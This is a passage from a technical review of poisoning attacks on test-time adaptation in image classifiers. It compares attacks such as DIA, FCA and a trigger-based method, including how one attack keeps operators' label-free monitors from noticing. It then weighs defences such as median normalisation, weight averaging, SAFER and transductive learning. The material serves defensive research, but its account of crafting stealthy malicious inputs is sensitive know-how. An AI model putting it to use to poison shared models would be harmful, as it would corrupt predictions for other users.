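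This protocol is not realistic in every respect. The attacker supplied half of all inputs, whereas DIA had needed only 5% on ImageNet-C. On a busy service, an attacker who sends as many images as all the other users together would be easy to notice. The attacker could also change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the limit of 8/255, which keeps changes almost invisible.

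DIA's weak performance also has more than one possible cause. In the adapted version, the attacker used half of its images as substitutes for the victims' images, so only the other half carried the attack. The makeup of the batches may also have mattered. Su and colleagues define a test batch as a mixture of poisoned and benign images, but their appendix describes poisoned batches placed between benign ones. If the experiments followed the appendix, the poisoned images could not affect the statistics used for benign ones, which is the main way DIA works. The results would then reflect the lack of shared batches as well as the lack of inside knowledge.

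### What the current weights are worth

Su and colleagues tested how the low-entropy attack, with its constraint on features, depends on the attacker's knowledge of the model. They averaged the benign error over TENT, EATA and SAR on CIFAR-10-C. The error was 27.74% when the attacker used only the source model, 42.02% when the attacker also trained a local copy on the system's responses, and 45.48% when the attacker used the live weights. For the high-entropy attack, the local copy worked as well as the live weights.

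Keeping the weights secret therefore gave little protection when the system returned class probabilities. Secrecy also cannot explain why DIA did so badly under the protocol, because TENT's error rose only from 26.04% to 27.02% when Su and colleagues gave DIA the trained copy and the constraint on features.

Rifat and colleagues found a similar result in batches that did mix malicious and benign images. Against TENT on CIFAR-10-C, DIA raised the error from 19.72% to 33.62% with the current weights and to 31.77% with only the source weights. The attacker with only the source weights still saw the benign images and their true labels. Together, these experiments suggest that the current weights were the least important part of the information DIA used.

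### An attack without labels

The labels mattered much more. Rifat and colleagues replaced the true labels in DIA with the model's own predictions, which an insider could plausibly see, and the attack nearly stopped working. They attribute this to errors in the predicted labels, but that can only be part of the reason, because about 80% of the predictions on CIFAR-10-C were correct before the attack.

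Their own label-free attack, the Feature Collapse Attack (FCA), builds on neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in a network's training. The features of each class gather tightly around a class average, these averages lie at equal distances from the overall average, and the network in effect assigns each input to the nearest one. FCA tries to disturb this arrangement in three ways:

1. It moves the features of benign images away from the average of their predicted class.
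2. It moves them towards the overall average, where classes are harder to tell apart.
3. It makes the features after adaptation as different as possible from those before, and gives more weight to images that the model labels with confidence.

None of these requires a true label. The third contributes most, and on its own it raised TeBN's error on CIFAR-10-C from 19.98% to 34.33%, compared with 38.87% for all three together.

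The table gives TENT's error on benign images when 40 images in each batch of 200 were malicious and no pixel value changed by more than 8/255.

| Benchmark | No attack | DIA with true labels | DIA with predicted labels | FCA | FCA with source weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 19.72% | 33.62% | 20.67% | 37.95% | 35.98% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 49.39% | 62.64% | 52.67% | 62.21% | 60.04% |
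| ImageNet-C | 42.33% | 50.65% | 45.11% | 50.63% | 48.55% |

FCA matched DIA on the two larger benchmarks and beat it on CIFAR-10-C. An attacker who has the labels can ignore them and use FCA instead, so DIA is not the strongest attack available to an insider, and its results do not set an upper limit on the risk.

The attacker again did only about 2 points worse without the current weights, but the comparison is flawed. Rifat and colleagues report a similar drop for TeBN, from 38.87% to 36.03% on CIFAR-10-C, even though TeBN never changes its weights. An attacker who has the source weights therefore already has the current ones, so something else must have differed between the two tests.

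The damage also depends on the network. Against TeBN on ImageNet-C, FCA raised the error rate by about 7 points for a ResNet-50 and by about 17 points, from 54.2% to 71.44%, for MobileNet-v2, a smaller network designed for phones.

FCA removes only one of DIA's assumptions and brings back another. The attacker still calculates the loss on the benign images in the batch, and so has to see those images. (A comparison table by Nguyen and Nguyen lists FCA as needing no access to user data, which does not fit FCA's algorithm.) The attacker also simulates the system's update while crafting the malicious images, and so has to know which TTA method the system runs. DIA's attacker did not need to know this.

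### Choosing victims with a trigger

An attacker who raises everyone's error rate gains little and is easy to notice. The backdoor-like attack by Nguyen and Nguyen affects only images that carry a trigger, and it works without the attacker seeing anyone else's images. Wu and colleagues had suggested that an attacker who lacks the benign images could substitute similar ones from the internet and optimise for the average case. Nguyen and Nguyen do much the same with the attacker's own images, regrouping them at random to simulate batches.

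The experiments used two triggers, a patch in the corners of the image and a faint wave pattern across all of it. The table gives the range of success rates over five TTA methods, all of which adapt the BN layers.

| Benchmark and network | Wave pattern | Corner patches |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-32 | 89.6% to 95.9% | 79.3% to 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C, ResNet-32 | 66.9% to 81.5% | 88.0% to 93.5% |
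| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 95.2% to 97.0% | 88.5% to 92.5% |

With no attack, the rate was below 4% in every case. The simulated batches account for much of the attack's success. FCA's original loss produced the chosen label in fewer than 8% of cases on CIFAR-10-C, but in 50% to 63% when Nguyen and Nguyen optimised it over simulated batches containing triggered images.

These results assume that the attacker supplies half of each batch. Average success fell to about 60% when the share varied evenly between 10% and 50%, and to about 38% when it varied over the same range but was usually close to 10%. The headline figure of about 90% also does not hold for every combination of model and data. On CIFAR-10-C with a ResNet-50 instead of a ResNet-32, success ranged from 37% to 76%.

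Nguyen and Nguyen also want the system's other predictions to look normal. An operator without labels cannot measure accuracy, but can watch for changes in the predictions. They therefore compared the attacked system with an unattacked one on three measures that need no labels:

- **Frequency of each predicted label.** The difference between the two systems, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 0.006, compared with more than 0.03 for the modified FCA. An operator watching for one label to become unusually common would probably see nothing.
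- **Distribution of prediction entropy.** The average shift was 0.23 for their attack and 0.60 for the modified FCA.
- **Agreement between predictions for an image and an altered copy of it.** The average change was 21.1 for their attack and 28.1 for the modified FCA.

The evidence for stealth is strongest on the first measure. In one test on CIFAR-10-C, removing the part of the objective that protects bystanders hardly changed the second and third measures (0.245 instead of 0.225, and 20.12 instead of 20.19). That part mainly kept the label frequencies normal. A monitor that compared predictions for altered copies might still detect the attack, depending on how much that measure normally varies. Normal label frequencies also don't prove that the bystanders got correct labels, because mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out.

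### The four attackers compared

| | DIA | Su and colleagues | FCA | Nguyen and Nguyen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Current weights | Source weights and responses to own images | Current weights; source weights in a second test | Source weights |
| Sees other users' images | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Needs their true labels | Only for indiscriminate and stealthy attacks | No | No | No |
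| Needs to know the TTA method | No | No | Yes | No |
| Attacker's share of inputs in the main tests | 2.5% to 20% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Largest change to a pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1 | No limit | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Victim's image unaltered | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it carries a trigger |

The two attackers who cannot see other people's images each supply half of the inputs. Submitting more images seems to partly make up for knowing less. An insider can tailor a few images to one batch, while an outsider has to prepare for many possible batches and needs more images to have the same effect. No experiment tests an attacker who has only an outsider's knowledge and supplies around 5% of the inputs without altering the victim's input, the combination that would worry most operators.

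### Distance from a deployed service

All four teams worked with image benchmarks, and Nguyen and Nguyen state that they did not target any deployed system. How well the results carry over to a live service depends first on whether it mixes different users' inputs. Wu and colleagues cite Google Cloud's documentation on online and batch prediction to support the premise that systems process inputs in batches. But a provider can offer batch prediction without combining different customers' inputs or adapting a model to them.

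Where a service does mix inputs, the attacker has to supply enough of them. Suppose a service receives 9,500 benign images a minute and groups all images into random batches of 200. An attacker would have to send 500 images a minute to make up 5% of the inputs, and 9,500 to make up half. At 5%, a batch would contain ten malicious images on average, but often as few as six or as many as fourteen. Random grouping would also split up images that DIA's attacker had designed to work together in one batch. An attacker with a single victim has an easier task, because a burst of submissions at the right moment might fill enough of the victim's batch.

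All four attackers know the source model. This is plausible when an operator adapts a well-known public model, but much less so when a company trains its own. Keeping the source model secret doesn't fully protect a system that retains its changes between batches, because neither Cong and colleagues' attacker nor the RIP attack needs the source weights in that case.

The benchmarks may make the attacks look easier than they would be on a service whose inputs are only slightly unusual. Nguyen and Nguyen found that their attacks succeeded more often when the corruption was more severe. With the wave pattern on CIFAR-100-C, their attack on TENT succeeded in 55% of cases at the mildest level and 77% at the most severe. They also added the triggers digitally. A sticker on a real object would vary in size, angle and lighting, and might shift the features less reliably.

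Operators could answer some of these questions from their own logs. They could measure how often inputs from unrelated accounts appear in the same batch, and the largest fraction of a batch that one account, or a group of accounts opened together, has ever supplied.

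## Defences and what they cost in accuracy

A defence for TTA has to limit how much one user's inputs can change another user's predictions, in case some inputs are malicious. But the model also learns about new conditions from those inputs, so limiting their influence can reduce the accuracy it gains by adapting to distribution shift. Wu and colleagues call this a utility-security tradeoff.

### A different tradeoff from the one in inductive learning

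Inductive learning has a well-known tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. Adversarial training helps a model withstand small changes to its input but causes more mistakes on unaltered inputs. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues list an accuracy of 94.78% for a standard Wide ResNet-28 and 87.02% to 88.25% for three adversarially trained versions.

A frozen model completely protects each user from other users' inputs. An operator who adapts the model at test time gives up some of that protection to gain accuracy.

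Running TENT on an adversarially trained network can recover much of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, but it makes the predictions depend on the batch again. When Wu and colleagues tried this on the network that scored 88.25%, its accuracy on clean images rose to 92.81%. Clean images are a distribution shift for a network trained on altered ones, and adaptation corrected part of that shift.

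### Removing the dependence

An operator can remove the dependence completely by freezing the model, adapting to each input separately, or adapting separately for each user.

Freezing the model loses all the accuracy gained from adaptation, which was 24 percentage points for TENT in Su and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10-C. Adapting to each input separately preserves some of the gain. In Schneider and colleagues' test, using the statistics of one image at a time kept a little over a third of it.

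Adapting separately for each user requires separate batches, separate statistics and separate copies of any weights that change. TENT changes only the scales and shifts of the BN layers, so the operator could keep storage small by storing those for each user and sharing the rest of the network.

The main drawback is that each estimate uses fewer inputs, but the protection does not depend on the attacker's share of the traffic. An attacker who opens a thousand accounts can spoil predictions only for those accounts.

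### Blending in the training statistics

Other defences leave users in shared batches and reduce how much each input can affect the rest. One of them is the blend of training and batch statistics introduced earlier, in which τ is the weight on the training statistics. With τ = 1 the layer normalises as in a frozen model, and with τ = 0 it uses TeBN. (A sentence about one of Wu and colleagues' graphs reverses these two ends, but their formula and results agree with this reading.)

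The blend also changes the derivative that measures how much a malicious value zᵢ affects the target's output. For one feature with weight w, let μ̄ be the blended mean and σ̄² = τσ²_train + (1 − τ)σ²_batch the blended variance. Then

∂f(xₜ)/∂zᵢ = −(w(1 − τ) / (nσ̄)) · (1 + (zₜ − μ̄)(zᵢ − μ_batch) / σ̄²)

The factor 1 − τ shrinks the effect and removes it at τ = 1. Wu and colleagues add that the effect is sure to fall as τ rises only if the training and batch statistics are similar. If a feature varied much less in training than in the batch, raising τ would also make σ̄ smaller, which would cancel part of the protection.

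In the 200-value example, τ = 0.6 was enough to keep the target's label, with a blended mean of 0.22. With a training variance of 1, the blend also limits the variance to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6.7, or about 3.28, so the target's normalised value is (0.5 − 0.22) / 1.81, or about 0.15. TeBN had reduced the benign input at 3 to 0.95, below a threshold of 1, but with the blend its normalised value is about 1.5.

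A moderate blend did not reduce accuracy on Wu and colleagues' benchmarks. Accuracy on corrupted images was generally highest at about τ = 0.5, usually by up to 2 points over TeBN, and fell sharply only above 0.7. The corruptions were of medium severity, and a larger shift would probably favour a smaller τ, because a larger τ leaves more of the shift uncorrected. An operator without labels from the new conditions has no direct way to find the best τ, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge as an open problem.

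Their second defence uses training statistics alone in the last few BN layers, which malicious images were found to disturb most, and the blend everywhere else. On ImageNet-C, with 20 malicious images in a batch of 200, doing this in the last eight layers reduced the success of targeted attacks by about 40 points. Extending it to 16 layers lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

Together, the two defences cut the attack's success rate on a standard model from 100% to about 50%. The attacker can respond by adding images. With 40 of them, the defences reduced the success rate by only about 20 percentage points, even with training statistics in the last 16 layers.

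Wu and colleagues also tested adversarially trained source models. With eight malicious images on ImageNet-C, the attack's success rate was about 80 percentage points lower than against the standard model, but with 32 it exceeded 70%. Before adaptation, the adversarially trained models were about 10 points less accurate than the standard one, but with TeBN they were about as accurate. On CIFAR-100-C they remained less accurate even after adaptation.

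Park and colleagues consider adversarial training impractical for TTA because the operator usually has no access to the training process. An operator who gets a specialised model from a supplier does lack this access, but Wu and colleagues downloaded their robust models from a public collection.

### Replacing the mean with the median

Median batch normalisation (MedBN), which Park and colleagues propose, changes how the layer calculates the centre of the batch. For one feature with values z₁ to zₙ, it uses

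η = median(z₁, …, zₙ)

ρ² = ((z₁ − η)² + … + (zₙ − η)²) / n

and normalises each value as (zᵢ − η) / ρ. It needs no retraining, and an operator can add it to any method that adapts BN layers.

A single malicious value can move a mean arbitrarily far. Park and colleagues prove that an attacker cannot do this to the median while malicious values make up less than half of the batch. The median of the whole batch then always lies between the smallest and largest benign values. If the median is a benign value, it is already in that range. If it is a malicious value, there must still be benign values on both sides of it, because there are too few malicious ones to fill either half.

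In the 200-value example, the malicious values are the ten largest in the batch. If the benign values follow a bell curve, the batch median is about 0.07, compared with a mean of 0.55. The target's normalised value is then (0.5 − 0.07) / 2.63, or about 0.16, so it stays positive. Raising the malicious values further would not move the median, so the attacker would need more of them. Forty would raise the median to about 0.33, roughly 55 would flip the target, and eighty would raise the median to about 0.98. The theorem guarantees only a finite shift, which can still be large.

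The variance is less well protected because ρ² is still an average. If the ten malicious values were 1,000 each, ρ would be about 224 and the target's normalised value would shrink to 0.002. Its sign would not change, but the outliers would still push the benign values closer together, as they do under TeBN.

The table shows Park and colleagues' results for TeBN at the highest severity of corruption, with and without the median.

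| Benchmark | Malicious images out of 200 | Centre | Error, no attack | Error on benign images, indiscriminate attack | Success of targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | Mean | 14.92% | 31.02% | 83.91% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | Median | 15.19% | 22.34% | 19.16% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | Mean | 40.08% | 59.80% | 91.78% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | Median | 40.77% | 48.55% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet-C | 20 | Mean | 66.62% | 81.46% | 97.78% |
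| ImageNet-C | 20 | Median | 69.55% | 69.74% | 0.36% |

On ImageNet-C, the median almost eliminated the effect of both attacks, but it added nearly 3 points of error when there was no attacker. The error probably rose because the network was trained with features centred on their means. When a feature's values are skewed, the median differs from the mean, so using it changes every normalised value.

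The median gives less protection as the attacker's share of the batch grows. On CIFAR-10-C, attacks with 80 malicious images in a batch of 200 succeeded in 38.27% of trials against the median and 99.47% against the mean. On CIFAR-100-C, attacks with the same number of malicious images succeeded against the median in only 4.27% of trials. The median also protected smaller batches less. With about a fifth of the images malicious, attacks against it on CIFAR-10-C succeeded in 19.16% of trials with batches of 200 and 29.14% with batches of 16.

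Park and colleagues also tried replacing the variance with a median-based measure of spread. The success rate of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10-C fell to 2.93%, but the error rate on ImageNet-C without an attack rose from 66.62% to 85.08%. The frozen ResNet-50 in Su and colleagues' experiments had an error rate of 82.08% at the same severity, so this defence would probably have removed the whole benefit of adapting.

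### Protecting the weights

The blend and the median protect the normalisation statistics. Su and colleagues tested four defences that mainly protect the weights:

- **Filtering.** The model learns only from inputs whose entropy is below 5% of the maximum. With ten classes, this requires a confidence of roughly 97% or more.
- **Augmentation.** The update encourages the same prediction for an input and for altered copies of it.
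- **Averaging.** The system keeps a second set of weights, which moves one thousandth of the way towards the latest weights at each update. It uses this slower model to make predictions and to guide later updates.
- **Restoration.** The system resets randomly chosen weights to their source values, each with a probability of 1%. If it does this at every update, a change has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 updates.

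They added these to plain entropy minimisation on CIFAR-10-C and ran their low-entropy and high-entropy attacks. The table shows the error on benign images.

| Defences in use | Low-entropy attack | High-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.07% | 73.86% |
| Restoration | 29.68% | 50.68% |
| Filtering | 46.24% | 35.86% |
| Filtering and augmentation | 24.01% | 20.05% |
| Filtering, augmentation and averaging | 20.22% | 19.76% |
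| All four | 20.41% | 20.30% |

With three defences, the error under attack was almost the same as the 19.72% that TENT had with no attacker. The results do not include the defended systems' error without an attack, so they do not directly show how much the defences reduce accuracy. But CoTTA, which combines augmentation, averaging and restoration, had an error of only 16.46% when unattacked. The main drawback of protecting the weights may therefore be the extra computing time and memory needed for the altered copies and the second set of weights.

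Filtering helped much less against the low-entropy attack, which Su and colleagues designed to get past such filters. Park and colleagues found the same weakness in the filters of two published methods, ETA and SoTTA. Malicious images made up 20% of each batch before filtering and at least 15% of the remaining inputs afterwards.

This kind of filter also acts too late to protect the shared statistics. The system must run an image through the network before it can measure the model's confidence, and by then the image has already affected the batch mean and variance. In Park and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-C, the targeted attack succeeded in 75.07% of trials against ETA, slightly more than the 72.36% against TENT, which has no filter.

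Averaging also works on the statistics. One method that Park and colleagues tested updates its running mean as

μ̂ₜ = 0.8 μ̂ₜ₋₁ + 0.2 μₜ

so a single batch contributes only a fifth of the mean. This reduced targeted success on CIFAR-10-C from 83.91% to 18.18%, about as much as MedBN did, and adding the median reduced it further to 8.67%.

But the running mean also preserves the effect of malicious inputs. If an attacker contaminates consecutive batches, they make up 67% of the mean after five batches and 89% after ten. In an indiscriminate attack, the error on benign images rose from 21.65% when only one batch was malicious to 28.79% when all were, but the success rate of targeted attacks did not rise.

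### Comparing altered copies of an input

Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, propose a defence called SAFER that an operator can add to an existing TTA method. It works as follows:

1. Make four randomly altered copies of each input. Each copy includes some smoothing, such as blur, to weaken any adversarial change.
2. Compute features for the original and the copies, and measure how strongly the features of each version correlate with those of the others across the batch.
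3. Discard the version that agrees least with the rest.
4. Average the remaining predictions, weighted by agreement, and use the result both as the output and to update the model.

Smoothing is meant to remove most of an adversarial change, so that the original image differs noticeably from its smoothed copies. Koziak and Guo tested this on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, by training on three of these styles and adapting to the fourth. The attacker used a separate model to craft changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value in a share of the test images. The table gives TENT's average accuracy over the four styles.

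| Defence added to TENT | No images altered | Half altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.35% | 53.08% | 27.83% |
| JPEG compression | 84.59% | 80.12% | 75.82% |
| Equal average over all versions | 84.34% | 80.39% | 76.78% |
| SAFER | 84.55% | 80.75% | 79.83% |

JPEG compression alone provided most of the benefit. SAFER added another 4 points when every image was altered, but less than one point when half were.

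These scores mostly measure protection against evasion, because they count mistakes on the altered images themselves. If images did not affect each other, altering half of them should put TENT's accuracy at about 56.6%, midway between its scores with none and all of them altered. Its actual accuracy was 3.5 points lower. SAFER's accuracy was 1.4 points below its own midpoint, which suggests that it may also reduce the harm altered images do to predictions on the others, but the experiment does not report accuracy on the unaltered images separately.

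MedBN did so badly here because a better estimate of the batch's centre cannot undo a change to the image that the model has to label. When all the paintings were altered, TENT's accuracy was 4.98% without MedBN's median and 4.57% with it.

SAFER lowered accuracy by less than a point on average on PACS, but sometimes by more on other benchmarks. On OfficeHome's real-world photographs, accuracy without an attack fell from 73.36% to 68.63%. The network also has to process five versions of every image. A variant, SAFER-A, gives the original more weight when it agrees with its copies. SAFER-A was 2.5 points more accurate than SAFER on the unaltered PACS paintings, but when all of them were altered, its accuracy was 48.44%, compared with 71.74% for SAFER.

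Under SAFER, predictions still depend on one another because it measures agreement over the whole batch. Other users' inputs can therefore affect which version it discards and how much weight it gives the rest.

### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence may stop existing attacks but fail against one designed to defeat it. The experiments differ in how much knowledge the attacker has.

| Defence | What the attacker in the test knew |
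|---|---|
| Blended or late-layer training statistics | The model's weights and the benign images; the published attack computes ordinary batch statistics |
| Adversarially trained source model | The robust model's weights and the benign images |
| MedBN | The weights, the whole batch with its labels, and the use of the median |
| Filtering, augmentation, averaging, restoration | The source weights and the system's responses; one attack was meant to pass a filter |
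| SAFER | Nothing about the deployed weights in the main tests; the random alterations in an additional test |

The additional test of SAFER used an attack that optimises its changes to an image over many random alterations of that image. Koziak and Guo report that this attack "does collapse" the defence, and they limit their claims to attackers who prepare images on a separate model without accounting for SAFER.

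MedBN faced the most demanding test in the table, because Park and colleagues had the attacker simulate the median while crafting the images. They also designed an attack that keeps the median of the malicious values close to that of the benign ones. This attack succeeded in 7.47% of trials against TENT with MedBN, less often than the standard attack (18.36%), so it adds little evidence that MedBN is secure.

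Even the standard attack may understate the risk. It improves the images by following gradients, but a small change to a value above or below the median doesn't move the median. The gradient through the median is therefore zero for nearly all malicious values, so the attacker gets little guidance on how to shift it. An attack that used a smooth approximation of the median while crafting the images might do better.

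Nguyen and Nguyen state that their trigger-based attack strongly resists existing defences. Their main tests are especially hard for MedBN, because the attacker supplies half of each batch and Park and colleagues' theorem covers only smaller shares.

None of these defences certifies that a benign input will keep its label whatever the attacker submits. The median theorem comes closest, and it can provide such a certificate for a single layer. In the 200-value example, any ten malicious values can only place the median between about −0.06 and 0.07, so a target at 0.5 stays positive whichever ten values the attacker chooses.

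The argument does not extend easily to a full network. The attacker can still change ρ, which matters if a later layer uses a nonzero threshold. Disturbances also pass from one BN layer to the next, so a proof would have to track a widening range of possible values through dozens of layers. Isolation avoids the problem because the attacker's input does not enter the calculation.

### When adapting is worth the risk

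Su and colleagues' error rates allow a rough calculation of when adapting is worthwhile. Suppose that an attacker targets a fraction p of deployments throughout their operation and leaves the others alone. Adapting and freezing give the same average error when

p = (frozen error − adapted error) / (attacked error − adapted error)

For TENT on CIFAR-10-C, the break-even share of attacked deployments is (43.81 − 19.72) / (73.86 − 19.72), or about 44%. Adapting gives a lower average error unless attackers target more than this share of deployments, poisoning half the inputs in each. The table repeats the calculation for other cases, using the most damaging attack in the main comparison for each.

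| Benchmark | Method | Frozen | Adapted, no attack | Adapted, attacked | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | TENT | 43.81% | 19.72% | 73.86% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10-C | EATA | 43.81% | 18.03% | 45.20% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10-C | CoTTA | 43.81% | 16.46% | 18.34% | None; adapting is better even under attack |
| CIFAR-100-C | TENT | 46.23% | 60.25% | 92.08% | None; freezing is better even without an attack |
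| CIFAR-100-C | SAR | 46.23% | 31.62% | 56.09% | 60% |
| ImageNet-C | TENT | 82.08% | 63.49% | 78.03% | None; adapting is better even under attack |

On CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA was more accurate than TENT without an attack and far more accurate under attack, so an operator choosing between the two would not have to give up accuracy for security.

The defence MedBN adds a little error in every batch but prevents a larger amount in attacked batches. Under Park and colleagues' indiscriminate attacks, it lowers the average error if attackers target more than about 3% of batches on CIFAR-10-C, 6% on CIFAR-100-C or 20% on ImageNet-C.

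Both calculations treat all mistakes as equally bad, which hides most of the harm from a targeted attack. In a batch with 180 benign images, one wrong label raises the error rate by only 0.56 percentage points. Even if an attacker succeeded in every batch, the operator would see almost no change in average accuracy.

Average error can be a misleading measure of a defence because it counts all mistakes equally. On ImageNet-C, MedBN raises error on benign images by 2.93 points, or about six more mistakes per 200 images, and prevents roughly one targeted mistake per attacked batch. It therefore causes more mistakes than it prevents, even if every batch is attacked. But the attacker chooses both the image and the wrong label in a targeted mistake, while the extra mistakes fall on images that nobody selected.

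Suppose attackers reach one batch in a hundred. MedBN is then worthwhile on ImageNet-C if a targeted mistake does more than about 600 times as much harm as an ordinary one, ignoring any damage to other images in the batch. On CIFAR-10-C, where using the median lowers accuracy much less, the threshold is about 83 times. Missing a weapon in a luggage scan could be that harmful, though a wrong tag on a holiday photograph hardly ever would be.

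## Transductive learning as a defence against adversarial inputs

The defences described so far limit what a model learns from other people's inputs. Other research starts from the opposite idea, that a defender who has seen the test inputs can resist an attack better than one who has not. The attacks in this research are mostly evasion attacks, so a result can show that transduction makes evasion harder without showing that it protects one user from another.

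### Choosing a model after the attacker has moved

With a frozen model, the attacker moves last. The developer publishes the model, and the attacker then looks for inputs that it gets wrong. A transductive defender reverses the order, because the attacker has to submit the altered inputs before the defender settles on a model. If L(F, U) is the loss of model F on altered test set U, then

min over F of [max over U of L(F, U)] ≥ max over U of [min over F of L(F, U)]

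The left side is the loss when the defender chooses first, and the right side is the loss when the attacker does. In *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021) use this inequality to show that the transductive defender is never worse off, and they also prove that it is sometimes much better off. For any ε below one third, they construct classification problems in which every inductive learner has a loss of at least (1 − ε)/2, while a transductive learner has a loss of at most ε. With ε = 0.1, the inductive loss is at least 45% and the transductive loss is at most 10%. They built these problems for the proof and leave open how far the result extends to other problems.

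### Abstaining on suspicious inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows the attacker to replace test inputs with anything. No fixed classifier can withstand this, because an attacker who finds one input that it gets wrong can submit that input 10,000 times, and the classifier will get every copy wrong. Letting the classifier abstain does not help if the input looks normal on its own, but a learner that sees the whole test set can detect the cluster of copies.

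Their algorithm, Rejectron, works with a fixed class of classifiers and assumes that one of them labels every input correctly:

1. Train a classifier h on n labelled examples.
2. Receive n test inputs. The attacker knows h and the training data, and may have replaced any number of these inputs.
3. Search the class for a classifier c that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many test inputs.
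4. Reject every input on which c and h disagree.
5. Repeat until no such c disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only those not yet rejected. Label these with h.

This works because the correct classifier is one of the candidates for c. It agrees with h on the training examples, so if h were wrong on more than a share ε of the accepted inputs, the search would find a suitable c and continue. The algorithm also rejects few unaltered test inputs, because they come from the same distribution as the training examples, and it never rejects a training example.

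The size of the guarantee depends on the VC dimension of the class, a measure of how flexible its classifiers are. Under the standard definition, given in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023), a class shatters a set of points if, for every possible way of labelling them, it contains a classifier that produces those labels. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, d = 2 for the class of classifiers that label an interval of the number line positive and everything else negative. These classifiers can label two points in all four ways, but they cannot label three points positive, negative, positive from left to right.

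With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of test inputs that Rejectron labels wrongly and the share of unaltered inputs that it rejects are each at most

ε* = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

For intervals with δ = 1%, this is about 7.6% when n = 10,000 and 0.9% when n is a million. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on the rate √(d/n) by more than logarithmic factors.

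The guarantee does not limit how many altered inputs the algorithm rejects, so the total share rejected can reach ε* plus the share that the attacker changed. The same holds for changes that no attacker made. If fog altered every photograph, the algorithm could reject them all and still satisfy the theorem, even though test-time adaptation is meant to label those photographs.

### Labelling altered inputs without abstaining

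Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, require a label for every input but limit how far the attacker can move each one. Natural test inputs come from the same distribution as the n training examples. The attacker, who knows the true labels and the learner's algorithm, can move each of n test inputs by a distance of up to r. When some classifier in the class is good enough to meet both conditions below, the learner does the following:

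1. Consider only classifiers that give the correct label to each training example and to every point within r of it.
2. Of these, keep the ones that give a single label to each received test input and every point within r of it. This label need not be correct, since the learner has no way to check.
3. Pick any classifier that remains and use it to label the test inputs.

The proof depends on the second condition. The learner receives only the altered version of an input, but the original is guaranteed to lie within r of it. The chosen classifier must therefore give both versions the same label, so it makes exactly as many mistakes on the altered inputs as it would on the originals.

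The rest is ordinary learning theory. Pool the 2n original inputs and split them at random into a training half and a test half. If a labelling is perfect on the training half, all its mistakes must have landed in the test half, and for more than εn mistakes the probability of this is at most 2^(−εn). A class of VC dimension d can label 2n points in roughly (2n)^d ways at most. Multiplying the two and setting the product equal to δ gives

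ε = (d log₂ 2n + log₂(1/δ)) / n

For intervals with n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, at most 0.35% of the labels are wrong, or 35 inputs.

This error is proportional to d, whereas the best bound known for inductive learners at the time contained 2^d. When d is 20, 2^d is about a million. The inductive task is harder because the classifier must be stable around inputs the learner has never seen, while a transductive learner needs stability only around the inputs it received. But the exponential bound is an upper limit, and nobody had proved that inductive learners need that many examples.

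### The benchmark behind the exponential gap

The two bounds also measure error against different standards. The inductive bound compares the learner with the best classifier in the class when the attacker can move inputs by r, while Montasser and colleagues compare theirs with the best when the attacker can move them by 2r. The distance doubles because the attacker can move an input by r, and the second condition then requires the classifier to be constant for another r around the new position.

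Suppose the natural inputs of two classes lie on a line with a gap of 3r between them. A threshold in the middle is 1.5r from the nearest input on each side, so it makes no mistakes when inputs move by r. Every threshold fails when they move by 2r, so the bound above no longer applies. A weaker bound still limits the error to twice that of the best classifier at distance 2r, plus a term that shrinks as √(d/n).

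Later work on inductive learning relaxed the standard in a similar way. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, compare their learner with the best classifier at distance (1 + γ)r, where γ can be any positive number. The number of examples they need is then also proportional to d, multiplied by the dimension of the input space and a logarithmic term in 1/γ. Their algorithm was complicated, but Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, found one with only two steps when a perfect classifier exists at the larger distance:

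1. Choose the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the training examples when each can move by (1 + γ)r.
2. Label a new input by the majority of that classifier's labels within a distance γr of it.

This method produces one fixed rule, so one user's input cannot affect another user's label. Ashtiani and colleagues note that the transductive result can be seen as a case of the same relaxed problem, with γ = 1 for distances on an ordinary space. Much of the exponential gap therefore came from the easier benchmark rather than from seeing the test inputs. The transductive bound still has the advantage of not growing with the input dimension, which is 3,072 for a small colour image. As of early 2025, the known inductive bounds without any relaxation were still exponential in d.

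Transduction may be a stronger defence when the classifier can also abstain. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) reject any input that lies within r/3 of the decision boundary. They then need a perfect classifier only at distance 2r/3, not 2r, so for the same data the defence tolerates changes three times as large. However, the learner cannot see the original inputs and may fail to find a classifier that meets the theorem's conditions, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee.

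### Retraining neural networks on the test inputs

These theorems say little about neural networks, whose VC dimension is usually too large for the bounds to be useful. The practical defences borrow the idea of learning from the test inputs but not the proofs. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, a follow-up by five of the seven researchers behind the first paper, test them in the following game:

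1. The defender trains an initial model on labelled data.
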